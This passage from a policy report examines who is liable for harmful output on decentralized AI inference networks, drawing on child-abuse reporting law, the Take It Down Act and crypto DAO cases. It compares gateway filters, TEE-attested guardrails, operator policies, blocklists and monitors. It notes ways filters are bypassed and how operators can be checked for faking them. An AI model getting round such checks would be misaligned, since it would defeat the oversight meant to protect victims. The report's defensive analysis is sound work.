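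If this claim succeeds, developers of open-weight models could be liable for images made in apps they have never seen. People harmed through decentralized networks could then sue a well-known developer instead of searching for an anonymous operator. The suit is against model developers, and no reported US case appears to have decided a claim against a node operator or a router that only passed requests along.

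A separate proposed class action over sexual images made with Grok is also continuing, after a judge refused in September to pause it or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). xAI is trying to put responsibility on users, and has sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Chutes and other networks could try similar suits under their terms.

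### The duty to report child abuse material

Federal law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material, but only once they know about it. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider with "actual knowledge" of an apparent violation must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for these reports. A provider may choose to report a violation that is only planned or imminent. The federal definition of child pornography includes realistic computer-generated images and altered pictures of real children, but not text.

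The statute explicitly exempts providers from having to look for this material. Congress reworded that exemption in 2018, replacing "seek" with "search, screen, or scan for", according to Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. A provider with fewer than 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 the first time and up to $850,000 after that.

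Whether a node operator is a "provider" is uncertain. The *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* replaced "electronic communication service providers and remote computing service providers" with "providers", but the law still defines the term by those two services. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. A gateway fits that definition quite well, and an operator who processes strangers' requests for pay could fit it too. The operator could argue that it serves only the gateway, not the public. Someone who runs a model at home for personal use isn't covered.

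If an operator does count as a provider, its duty depends on what it knows.

| Operator's situation | Actual knowledge | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Could read prompts and answers but never looks | No | No |
| Software flags an image, but nobody reads the alert | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sees the image, or gets a complaint that identifies it | Yes, or very probably | Yes |
| Can't read anything because of encryption | No, unless someone else provides evidence | Usually no |

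The second row matters for AI Horde because its workers automatically scan every image. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that no person had noticed the problem because software had reviewed the scam ads. The judge replied that Meta couldn't claim ignorance just because a program did the first check. Goldman objects that the judge never properly examined when a machine can be said to "know" something. *Bouck* was about fraud, so it doesn't decide what counts as knowledge under the reporting law. An automatic flag is also weak evidence when many flags are false alarms.

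Still, this question never arises for an operator that doesn't use a scanner. The reporting law therefore gives operators a small incentive not to scan, although that decision could make them liable for negligence.

US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge in criminal cases if a person believed that a crime was highly likely and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An operator who received several credible complaints and then turned on encryption to avoid seeing more might meet this test, but one who joined a confidential network to protect users' privacy does not. Section 230 wouldn't protect the operator, because it doesn't apply to federal crimes.

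#### What an operator could report

The operator may know very little that would help the police. On AI Horde, it could report the image and prompt, but only the gateway could add the user's account and internet address. The safest course may be to give the gateway the job number but not the image, since sending an illegal image to anyone other than the authorities could itself be a crime.

The law leaves most of a report's contents to the provider's discretion, so even a company that has all this information may not send a useful one. According to Michigan Public, another plaintiff in the California case says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one childhood photograph. The complaint alleges that the company sent NCMEC a single report about her, with none of the images, and withheld his internet address when officials asked for it. NCMEC wrote in March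 that many companies' reports contain too little information to act on.

A provider that files a report must also preserve the report's contents for a year. A company can set up secure storage for this, but a volunteer would have to keep the evidence safe at home. A network whose privacy policy rules out retaining prompts needs to add an exception for these records.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required "covered platforms" to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

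A covered platform is a public website or application that mainly provides a forum for content from its users. The definition also includes services that publish or host non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business, but excludes email and internet access providers.

An image application with a public gallery could therefore be covered if sharing is its main purpose. An application that sends each image only to the user who requested it probably isn't, unless it specialises in fake nudes. Most node operators also fall outside the definition, and an operator that deletes each image after delivering it would have nothing to remove.

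The Act doesn't require anyone to stop a model from making the image. If a user makes a fake nude of a classmate and posts it on a social network, the classmate can get that network to take it down, but the user can return to the application and make another.

### Why state frontier laws probably miss these networks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold for large frontier developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 targets the same kind of company and takes effect at the same time.

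Node operators and gateways don't usually train models, so they don't meet the first part of California's test, however many requests they handle. Many of the models they run also took too little computation to train to reach California's threshold. A common estimate of the number of operations used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, Llama 3 70B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold. Telegram may have enough revenue to meet the second part of the test, but running other developers' models on Cocoon wouldn't make it a frontier developer.

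If a network served a model above the threshold, these laws would apply to the company that trained the model. That company would have to publish its plans for managing severe risks, but the network wouldn't have to follow those plans or add a filter.

State laws against particular harms are a bigger concern for the networks. Minnesota passed a law against "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and xAI sued to block it in summer 2026. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that the judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent. Techdirt dislikes such apps but argues that the law isn't narrowly tailored. If that is right, the law could also create problems for a gateway that offers general-purpose image models.

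In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked officials to propose that Congress create a national framework overriding many of those laws, with an exception for child safety. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so developers and operators still have to follow each state's rules unless a court or Congress overrides those rules.

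## Can protocol designers and token holders be held liable?

Protocol designers and token holders can decide which models a network runs and whether its software includes a filter, though they don't handle users' requests. The closest US cases on their liability come from cryptocurrency, where courts have had to decide who is responsible for widely used software that no single company controls.

Arguments about these cases often confuse four acts:

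- Publishing code, so that anyone can copy and run it.
- Running a service with the code, for instance through a website or a gateway.
- Keeping the power to change the code, through administrator keys or votes.
- Profiting from the code, through fees or coins that rise in value.

A programmer who posts a model-serving program online has only published code, while a foundation that publishes one may also run a gateway, be able to update the program and hold a reserve of the network's coins.

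All four cases below involve code published on the Ethereum blockchain, so publishing doesn't explain their different outcomes. The table orders them by how much control people kept over the code.

| Case | Running a service | Power to change the code | Profit | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ooki | A website took orders for trades | Token holders, by vote | Fees went to a shared treasury | The group lost by default |
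| Lido | A group with over 70 employees pooled users' coins | Token holders, by vote | The group kept 5% of users' rewards | A judge let claims against the group and three investors proceed |
| Storm | Disputed | Nobody could change the main contracts after 2020 | Some token holders received fees | One conviction and two undecided charges |
| Van Loon | The main contracts ran automatically | Nobody, for the main contracts | Some token holders received fees from an optional add-on | The government couldn't sanction the unchangeable code |

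### Ooki and the keys

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, brought the Ooki case. The company bZeroX had built a program for making leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, held administrator keys that let them change the code, pause trading and move funds. In August 2021 they passed the keys to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that governs software through token holders' votes. The DAO later renamed itself Ooki DAO. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*, Kistner told users that when regulators demanded compliance, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

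In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the DAO was an association and that the law on commodity trading applies to associations as well as companies. Industry groups argued that token holders' votes didn't place any trades. Orrick replied that the holders controlled the keys that controlled the program. He fined the DAO $643,542 for three violations and ordered the removal of its website.

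The DAO never appeared in court, so Orrick had to assume that the CFTC's factual claims were true. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that the judgment held no individual member personally liable. *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, by the law firm Kramer Levin, points out that the judgment also left unclear who could be liable as a member. The founders had already settled separately, accepting a $250,000 penalty and a ban on taking part in the DAO.

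### Lido and accidental partnerships

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), from the same district court, goes further towards making individual token holders liable. Lido pools people's Ether, Ethereum's currency, and uses it as a deposit to earn rewards for checking transactions. Its founders created a billion voting tokens and kept 64% for themselves and early investors. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 tokens on an exchange in 2023 and lost money. He sued Lido and four investment firms, arguing that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities.

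A company that appeared on Lido's side argued that Lido was just software and so could not be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, because Lido had a treasury, employees and votes, which he called "the actions of an entity run by people". He found that the plaintiff, Samuels, had plausibly described Lido as a general partnership.

Under California law, two or more people form a general partnership when they carry on a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Partners are normally jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can collect the whole debt from any one of them. If a partnership owes $1 million and the creditor can find only one partner, who holds 2% of the tokens, that partner may have to pay all of it and then try to recover $980,000 from the others.

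Voting matters because a partner has to share in running the business. Chhabria compared the four firms on this point:

- Paradigm had reportedly guided Lido's development and written code for it.
- Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million of tokens and announced that it would take part in governance.
- Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote to sell itself more tokens. Chhabria found this a closer call but let the claim proceed.
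- Robot Ventures had only bought tokens, as far as the complaint showed, so Chhabria dismissed the claim against it.

Samuels argued that only holders with a meaningful say in Lido's decisions were partners, which would exclude most small holders. Chhabria accepted that for now, but said later evidence might show that the partnership was narrower, perhaps only the founders, or that it included everyone who had voted or held a token. When the CFTC settled with Ooki's founders, it had treated a single vote as enough to make a token holder a member.

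The ruling alarmed the industry. Qureshi's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable For Lido DAO's Actions* reports Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that even a forum post might now create liability. In DL News' *Why a16z's uproar over the Lido DAO ruling is 'overblown'*, Nathan van der Heyden of Aragon, which makes DAO software, called such reactions "overblown" because the judge had only let the case continue. He is right about that, but a small token holder could still face years of uncertainty. Duane Morris (2025) reports that in September 2025 the court found that the right to arbitrate had lapsed because of months of litigation.

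### Code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash, the service for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, was governed differently from Ooki. Users put coins into a shared pool and later use a password to withdraw the same amount to a different address. Programs called smart contracts run the pools. In 2020 the developers held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants in which they gave up their power to change the pool contracts. Token holders could still vote on some optional features, but they couldn't alter the pools.

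After the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, six users sued. The law let the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024) that the unchangeable contracts weren't property. The court reasoned that property is something people can own, and that nobody could control these contracts or exclude anyone from using them (summarized in Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The judges accepted that North Korean hackers had used the service and suggested that Congress might update the law.

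The decision is narrow. The law firm BCLP argues in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that the ruling probably wouldn't protect a network whose DAO can still change the code or exclude users. The court also ruled only on the government's power to block the code and didn't decide whether the people who wrote it had broken any law.

### Roman Storm's trial

Prosecutors pursued that second issue against Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers. *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (2025), the verdict form from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, lists three conspiracy charges: conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and to violate sanctions. In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge and couldn't agree on the other two.

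The licensing charge was the easiest to prove because, according to the law firm Venable (2025), prosecutors needed to show only that Storm knowingly and intentionally failed to get a licence. Venable calls the verdict an important precedent, but a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and the judge could still overturn it.

Storm asked for an acquittal on 30 September 2025. He argued that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group. DL News reports that he also argued that prosecutors hadn't proved criminal intent and had brought the case in the wrong place. In December his lawyers added a First Amendment argument (Inner City Press, 2026).

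In March 2026 prosecutors said they would retry the two undecided charges. The defence then cited *Cox v. Sony*, a recent Supreme Court decision about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. According to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026), prosecutors replied that *Cox* didn't apply because Storm and Tornado Cash had taken no meaningful steps to curb illicit use.

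Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard Roman Storm's acquittal request in April. Part of the dispute was about what Tornado Cash's website did, and the head of the DeFi Education Fund accused prosecutors of misrepresenting it (Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*). The website's role matters because running a website for users is closer to running a service than publishing code is. Failla first set the retrial for 26 October 2026, but in late August, with the acquittal request still undecided, she moved it to 26 April 2027 (The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026)).

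#### Protection for developers

In an April 2025 memorandum, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to target services such as Tornado Cash for their users' crimes or for unwitting breaches of regulations. *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness* (Raymond and Akbari, 2025) treats Storm's trial as one of the first signs of how the department would apply the memorandum. Developers can't rely heavily on it, because the trial went ahead anyway and a later administration could withdraw it.

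A statute would be more dependable. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which members of Congress have proposed in several versions, would establish that developers who don't control users' funds aren't money transmitters. The House of Representatives included similar language in the CLARITY Act, a broader cryptocurrency bill that it passed in July 2025. But this protection concerns financial licensing and registration, so someone harmed by an AI answer could still sue the network's designer for negligence.

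### How far the cases reach AI output

The rulings on who can be sued apply fairly directly to AI networks, because a group of voters can be an association or a partnership whether it trades currency or runs chatbots. In California, partners are liable for all of a partnership's obligations, which can include compensation for injuries. Chhabria cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, an earlier case about Ooki's predecessor, in which another California court let users pursue alleged partners for the group's negligence. Of these cases, it is the closest to a claim about a missing safety filter, though it concerned stolen cryptocurrency.

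However, these rulings don't establish what legal wrong an AI network would have committed. Ooki and Lido allegedly failed to register, and the jury convicted Storm over a missing licence. The US has no such licence for running an AI model. A person harmed by an AI answer would have to prove a different wrong, such as negligence or a defective product, before asking which token holders must pay.

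A partnership also requires a business run for profit. AI Horde's volunteers earn only kudos, which they may not sell, so they have a good argument that they aren't partners. They could still be liable for their own actions.

The undecided charges against Storm are more relevant to filters than his conviction is. The prosecutors' complaint that Tornado Cash did little to stop criminals closely resembles one that could be made about an unfiltered AI network. But they charged him with conspiracy, which requires an agreement to commit a crime. A designer who merely leaves out a filter hasn't made such an agreement, though one who advertises the network to people seeking illegal images faces much greater legal risk.

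*Van Loon* applies least well to AI inference networks. An unchangeable contract keeps running for as long as Ethereum does, without anyone choosing to run that particular contract. An AI model runs only if operators load it onto their machines, and they can stop at any time. Unchangeable code might handle a network's payments, but operators would still control whether the model runs.

### Three decisions a network might make

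#### Hosts vote for a model with weak refusals

Suppose tests show that an image model rarely refuses harmful requests, and a network's hosts then vote to admit it, as Gonka's hosts can. A user makes a sexual image of a classmate with the model, and the classmate sues for negligence.

The classmate could probably sue the hosts as a group, but proving that they are partners would be harder. Each host owns its own machines and earns money from its own work, so the hosts could compare themselves to stallholders who vote on a market's rules. The classmate would reply that they jointly run one service and all profit from it. California treats profit-sharing as evidence of a partnership, but not as a requirement for one. On a network like Gonka, where votes come from computing work, every voter also takes part in the business, unlike someone who buys a few tokens on an exchange.

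If the hosts are partners, a host who voted against the model could owe as much as one who voted for it. The classmate might also sue the "yes" voters for their own carelessness. That claim is fairer because it would spare the "no" voters, but the classmate would have to show that the "yes" votes made a difference and that the voters knew or should have known about the test results. A blockchain record of the votes would help show that they made a difference, if someone could connect each wallet to a person.

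#### A foundation ships software without a filter

A foundation that only publishes free software has the strongest case against liability, because operators can read the code, add a filter or use other software. EU product liability law also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The foundation's position weakens if it sends automatic updates to every operator, runs the main gateway and holds tokens that gain value as the network grows. It then looks more like a company selling a product, and the missing filter looks like the kind of design choice that the judge in *Garcia* let a family sue over. Repeated reports of people using the default software to make child abuse images would strengthen the case against it, because it could no longer say the harm was unforeseeable. A foundation is also much easier to sue than a scattered group of hosts, since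 it has a name, an address and perhaps some money.

#### A team gives up its upgrade keys

A team that hands its keys to token holders is doing what Ooki's founders, Bean and Kistner, did. The token holders can still add a filter by voting. If team members keep voting or promoting the network, they may also be liable for what the group does. The CFTC's order covered Bean and Kistner's conduct before and after they gave up the keys.

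If a team destroys the keys that let it change its protocol, as Tornado Cash's developers did, a court can hardly order it to change the code. But the team may still be responsible for what it designed and released, and for any website or gateway it continues to run. Roman Storm, one of those developers, went on trial even though he had been unable to control the Tornado Cash pools since 2020.

### Would liability leave nobody able to add a filter?

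Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, opposed the agency's approach to Ooki partly because it would give token holders a good reason never to vote. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions Against*, Mersinger (2022) imagined two token holders, one of whom votes once on an unrelated proposal. Only the one who voted would be liable for everything the DAO does wrong. Even someone who votes to make the DAO obey the law would take on this risk.

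On an AI network, a host who voted to add a filter could become as liable as one who voted against it. Designers might then destroy their keys to protect everyone, and nobody could add a filter to the protocol later. Kistner's remark shows that avoiding regulators can be a motive for giving up control, and *Van Loon* gives designers another reason to make code unchangeable. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that developers who keep code upgradable may expose it to sanctions, even though legislation on DAOs can require upgradable code.

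Mersinger would instead have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting, which requires knowing and intentional help. Under that test, a vote for a filter would create no liability, nor would an uninformed vote on another matter. Because it would also excuse many careless voters, the test is better at protecting governance than at compensating victims.

Another reply is that voters can protect themselves without giving up control. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, recommends forming a corporation or a limited liability partnership. Voters could then vote to add a safety filter without risking their savings over every decision the group makes. But if the new entity has no money, an injured person may win a judgment and collect nothing.

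AI networks also have a commercial reason to stay open to updates. Tornado Cash's pools can do the same job for years, but an AI network that couldn't add new models would soon lose its users. Most designers will probably keep some way to update the network, whatever the courts decide about token holders' votes.

The objection is therefore convincing against liability for voting itself, but much less so against liability for knowingly helping to cause harm. Freezing the protocol wouldn't always prevent filtering, because gateways and application developers could still screen any requests they can read. Filtering would be harder on a confidential network. If its frozen code accepted only machines with one approved software fingerprint, nobody could add a filter inside the TEE.

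## Which arrangements would give each safety check a clear owner?

A network can decide in advance who must run each safety check, so that a court doesn't have to work it out after someone is harmed. There are seven main ways to do this, and a network can combine several.

| Arrangement | Who runs the check | Who pays | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral infrastructure | Application developer | Developer | Developer |
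| Gateway filter | Gateway | Gateway, through its fees | Gateway |
| Filter inside the protected code | Operators' machines, automatically | Users, through a slower and dearer service | Whoever approved the filter, or an operator who bypassed it |
| Signed policies | Each operator | Operator, who may charge more | Operator who broke its policy, or gateway that ignored it |
| Shared blocklists | Whoever applies the list | The people who maintain it, often volunteers | Whoever applies the list |
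| Monitors and deposits | Operators filter and monitors check them | The network, through fees or new coins | Operator, up to the size of its deposit |
| Legal default | The party named in law, or its contractors | That party at first | That party, who can then recover money from others |

### The application filters and the infrastructure stays neutral

Under this arrangement, gateways and operators run whatever they receive, and each application developer decides what to block. Its supporters mainly want to resist censorship. Delphi Digital (2026), a cryptocurrency research company, imagines the US government banning companies from serving a powerful Chinese open-weight model. In this scenario, cloud companies and routers comply and Hugging Face removes the files, but copies keep running on decentralized networks, which have no central authority to receive the order. The article calls these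 networks "a hedge against censorship of intelligence", whether the censor is a government or an AI lab. Its author, who owns tokens in some of the projects covered, considers this outcome inevitable but does not argue that it is good.

Others made a fuller case in *Upcoming proposal and discussion on content moderation*, a thread started in December 2021 on the forum of the Internet Computer, a blockchain that hosts whole applications. One participant compared the network to a common carrier, such as a telephone company, which isn't responsible for what callers say. On this view, a network that voluntarily removes some content would lose that defence and become responsible for the rest. Another participant argued that removing content from a blockchain is pointless because someone will upload it again within minutes, so any policing has to happen in the layers above.

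Kleppmann, writing about social networks, objects that the threat often comes from other users rather than a totalitarian state. A network that can't stop anyone also protects people who abuse others. On an AI network, a user who dislikes one application's filter can switch to another application or write a simple one without a filter.

Supporters can reply that infrastructure companies filter clumsily. Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2025) describes a policy that required illegal sports streams to be blocked within 30 minutes of a rights holder's request and repeatedly blocked legitimate services, including Google Drive. Such errors are a good reason to keep infrastructure filters narrow, but they don't show that a network should have none. The comparison with a telephone company is also weak, because a node operator's machine produces the words it sends rather than only carrying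 them.

### The gateway filters

A gateway holds the accounts and payments, so it can detect repeated attempts and ban the person making them. One filter there also covers every application that uses the gateway.

Commercial gateways already sell tools for safety checks. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* checks both prompts and answers for harmful content, whichever provider runs the model. OpenRouter's version includes spending limits, restrictions on models and providers, and defences against attempts to override a model's instructions (Moberg, 2026, *Guardrails*). OpenRouter also lets customers write their own patterns for text to block. But customers choose these settings, so the tools mainly protect a business from attacks and leaks, and do little to protect the public from a customer who wants harmful answers. To own the safety check, a gateway would need a filter that customers couldn't turn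 off.

Users lose privacy because the gateway has to read every prompt. A gateway could partly address this by adopting the rule Google uses for its own models. According to OpenRouter, since 18 October 2026 Google has kept no prompts by default on its Vertex cloud service, but it may keep a prompt for up to 90 days if its safety classifiers flag it. The gateway would still read everything, but an attacker who broke in later would find far fewer stored prompts.

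#### How the Internet Computer came to filter at its gateways

The Internet Computer first tried to settle a dispute over content by vote. According to the forum thread, a company that ran some of the network's machines received a copyright notice from Nintendo in December 2021, after someone uploaded software for playing Super Mario 64. The company told DFINITY, the foundation behind the network.

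A participant in the thread explained that node operators couldn't remove a single application from their machines, and that the data centre could unplug their servers if they ignored the notice. The game would stay up unless its owner took it down or the network's token holders voted to delete it.

DFINITY said it would abstain. At one point, a voter reported 5.2 million votes for removal and 6,200 against, and had no idea who had cast the 5.2 million. Then the game's owner took it down voluntarily. DFINITY voted against the proposal after all, to make sure that the network didn't delete the now harmless application. The vote therefore never showed whether token holders could decide a contested case well, but the debate identified several reasons to doubt it:

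- Voters lacked expertise. One admitted to having no idea how to judge Nintendo's claim, and another suggested a jury of about ten randomly chosen reviewers.
- Votes cost money. One participant asked what would stop Nintendo or Disney from buying enough tokens to win. In *Boundary Nodes as Censors*, a related thread, another described token voting as "merely the powerful deciding".
- Few people voted. The most popular votes without DFINITY's participation had drawn about 15% of the voting power, and a proposal could pass with a turnout of only 3%.
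- Votes were slow. If someone uploaded 1,000 copies of a banned file, the token holders might need to vote 1,000 times.

The community eventually chose a different system, described in Internet Computer Wiki's *Content Filtering via Boundary Nodes*. Anyone should be able to run a gateway, which the network calls a boundary node, and each gateway's operator decides what to serve and takes responsibility for it. A participant in *Boundary Node Roadmap* made a good argument that putting gateway filters to a vote would be dangerous for operators, because the police and domain registries will hold them responsible whatever the voters wanted.

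The most useful lesson for AI networks is that whoever decides what to block should also answer for the decision. Voting on individual AI requests would work even less well than voting did in the game, because an answer reaches the user in seconds. Voters could still set general rules, such as which models or filters a network accepts.

Gateway control also has problems. DFINITY's *CODE OF CONDUCT icp0.io (ic0.app) BOUNDARY NODES* gives DFINITY "sole discretion" over what it blocks at its own gateways. An application's owner can appeal by email, but DFINITY can't identify owners, so it doesn't notify them when it blocks them. A blocked owner can also use another gateway or set one up. This protects against unfair blocking, but on an AI network it would also let harmful users move to a gateway with no filter. A network like Gonka, which already keeps an allowlist of gateways, could prevent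 that by admitting only gateways that run a minimum filter.

### The protocol requires a filter inside the protected code

On a confidential network, the gateway can't read prompts, so the best place for a shared filter is inside the TEE, where the operator can't remove it undetected. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system of this kind for AI agents. Combined with the checks in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), it suggests how a gateway or a user's software could confirm that the filter ran:

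1. The client sends the machine a new random number, which must appear in the machine's certificate. This stops the operator from reusing an old certificate.
2. The client checks the certificate's signature and fingerprints, as with any confidential service. The fingerprints must match an approved list, and they must cover the filter and its settings as well as the other protected software.
3. If everything matches, the client sends the request.
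4. A second certificate arrives with the answer. It contains a short code computed from the request and the answer, which shows that the approved program produced that answer to that request.

The client needs only about 5 milliseconds to check a certificate. Jin's team tried changing a line of the filter's code, altering the certificate and altering the answer, and the check caught every attempt. But the protection made everything slower. Based on the sum of the average times, a filtered chat reply took about 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the same filter on an ordinary server. The protected server also cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the agent.

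A confidential network might have more overhead than that, because it would have to run both the filter and the model inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Jin's team sent text to outside services for both, so their TEE held only the software that connected them.

The main objection is that a certificate proves only that a filter ran. In a test by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe text, and they warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. One reply is that the arrangement works with any filter, so a network can replace a poor one, though someone would need the power to do that.

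#### Who chooses the filter, and who may update it?

Whoever controls the list of approved software chooses the safety filter. *TrustMee* (2026) describes the standard model of attestation, in which one party checks the certificate and another, the "reference value provider", supplies the values to compare it with. If a network's designers supply the list, they choose the filter, but if each application developer supplies its own, a developer can approve software with no filter.

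Jin and colleagues think the choice of filter should come from a community process that draws on research, shared tests and attempts to break the filters. Few ordinary users will examine the code. However, a community can recommend a filter even if no one has the authority to install it.

Updates are riskier than the first choice because they often have to happen quickly. Every updated machine will fail the check until someone adds the new fingerprint to the list. Whoever can add fingerprints could also approve a version that secretly copies prompts or blocks political speech.

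A network could give this job to five independent organizations and require three of them to sign each update. They would publish the code a week before it took effect, so that outsiders could inspect it and the network's voters could reject it. The list would accept both the old and new versions for a few days while operators upgraded. In an emergency, the organizations could remove a broken version immediately, but they would still have to give a week's notice before adding a new one. This wait might stop the service for several days, which is a serious drawback, but a rushed update could expose every user's prompts.

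This arrangement would give the filter a clear owner, because the signers would be named organizations that approved a particular version. They would probably want insurance or a legal limit on their liability. Users would still have to trust the hardware, because a TEE "does not remove trust, it relocates it", according to Delphi Digital.

### Operators publish policies and the gateway routes requests to match

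AI Horde's volunteers already choose what their own workers will block. A network could build on this by having each operator publish a short file listing the categories it blocks, the filter and version it uses, what it records and where to send complaints. The operator would sign the file with the key that receives its payments, so it couldn't later deny making those promises. The gateway would send each request to an operator whose policy suits the application.

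The strongest argument for this arrangement is that laws and tastes differ. A children's tutoring application could require strict operators, while a novelist could use more permissive ones. Operators could also refuse work that is illegal in their country without imposing that country's law on everyone else.

OpenRouter, a large router, already reports whether a model's top provider moderates content, using the "is_moderated" field in its *TopProviderInfo*. The field is only true or false, so it doesn't show what the provider blocks, and it doesn't cover other providers that may offer the model. Customers can already route requests by whether providers store data, so routing by policy is practical. They can also list the providers they will accept, so a developer could select moderated ones by hand. But when a customer leaves the choice to OpenRouter, its default routing balances price,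 speed and reliability, so filtering doesn't help a provider win work.

The main objection is again the weakest-link problem. Harmful users would look for the most permissive operators, and they could find them by reading the published policies. The best reply is to set a minimum policy for all operators, covering content such as sexual images of children, and let operators differ only by being stricter.

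Operators could also lie about their filters. A gateway can check by sending test prompts that the promised filter should block. If that filter misses 5% of harmful prompts and its errors are independent, it would miss three test prompts in a row about once in 8,000 trials. An operator whose machine answers all three is probably not running the filter.

### Operators and gateways share blocklists

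Blocklists let one party learn from another's bad experience. The best evidence on how they work comes from the social network Mastodon. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, examined 1,807 servers with at least ten active users and interviewed 12 people, nearly all of whom ran or moderated servers.

Only 364 of the servers (20.1%) published the list of other servers they blocked, and fewer than one in ten (169) also gave reasons. Among servers with at least 1,000 users, 45.3% published their lists, compared with 13.9% of the smallest servers. Spam was the most common reason for blocking, cited by 69.8% of the servers that gave reasons, while 33.7% cited child abuse material.

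Some people combine many servers' blocklists into one that others can copy. One combined list, Seirdy Tier-0, includes a server only if at least 15 of 27 source lists block it. Such a rule can prevent many mistakes. If 27 independent sources each had a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a particular innocent server, there would be a 75% chance that at least one did, but almost no chance that 15 did. In practice the sources may not be independent, because some tools automatically copy blocks from one server to another. Outsiders can't easily check this, since Seirdy Tier-0 doesn't name its sources.

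The people interviewed disagreed about how much mistakes matter. One thought that blocking a server by mistake was "not the end of the world", because someone would complain and the moderator could fix it. That person worried more about gaps and warned that a list based on the biggest servers' decisions would fail to protect minorities. Another feared that hostile groups could get innocent people blocked by mass-reporting them. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording who made each block, when and why.

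Altered models, such as one retrained on abuse images, are the best entries for a shared blocklist on an AI network. A model's fingerprint contains no personal data, and anyone can confirm that it matches. But someone can change the fingerprint by altering the file slightly, so the list would need constant updates. Lists of user accounts would do more to stop repeat offenders, but only gateways could use them. These lists would also need an appeals process and an expiry date for each entry. No blocklist can stop a harmful request from someone who hasn't been caught before.

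#### What networks could borrow from email

Email providers have a similar problem with spam, which can come from any of many independent servers. In CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, Justin Philip Flores argues that AI services should copy how mail providers verify where a message came from, share reports on each sender's reputation, and apply a policy on what to deliver. According to Flores, these standards spread because a few large mail providers required them, and other companies had to follow or lose access to those providers' users. Flores wrote a proposed AI standard and has a declared interest in its adoption.

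The comparison with spam filtering has an important limit. People are glad when their provider blocks spam, but someone who asks an AI model for help with a weapon wants the answer and will try to avoid any service that blocks it.

It works better between gateways and operators. A gateway could sign every request it forwards, and operators who can read the requests could report what share their filters flag. The classifier from the earlier example flags about 1% of ordinary traffic, so a gateway with 10% of its requests flagged would stand out. Operators could then refuse its work until it improved, without learning who its users were. Flores suggests that governments drive adoption by requiring the standard for AI services that they buy or that children can use. On decentralized networks, a large router could do the same by refusing to list operators that don't take part. OpenRouter has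 already cut off providers over how they handled data.

### The network pays monitors and takes deposits

Some networks pay people to monitor other participants. One example is the "AI Alignment Nodes" of 0G, a blockchain project for AI. 0G's *AI Alignment Nodes* says they will check whether AI outputs meet quality and safety standards and flag harmful behaviour. However, 0G's *Introduction* describes their initial job as monitoring whether the network's other machines follow its technical rules, and leaves the monitoring of AI models for "the near future".

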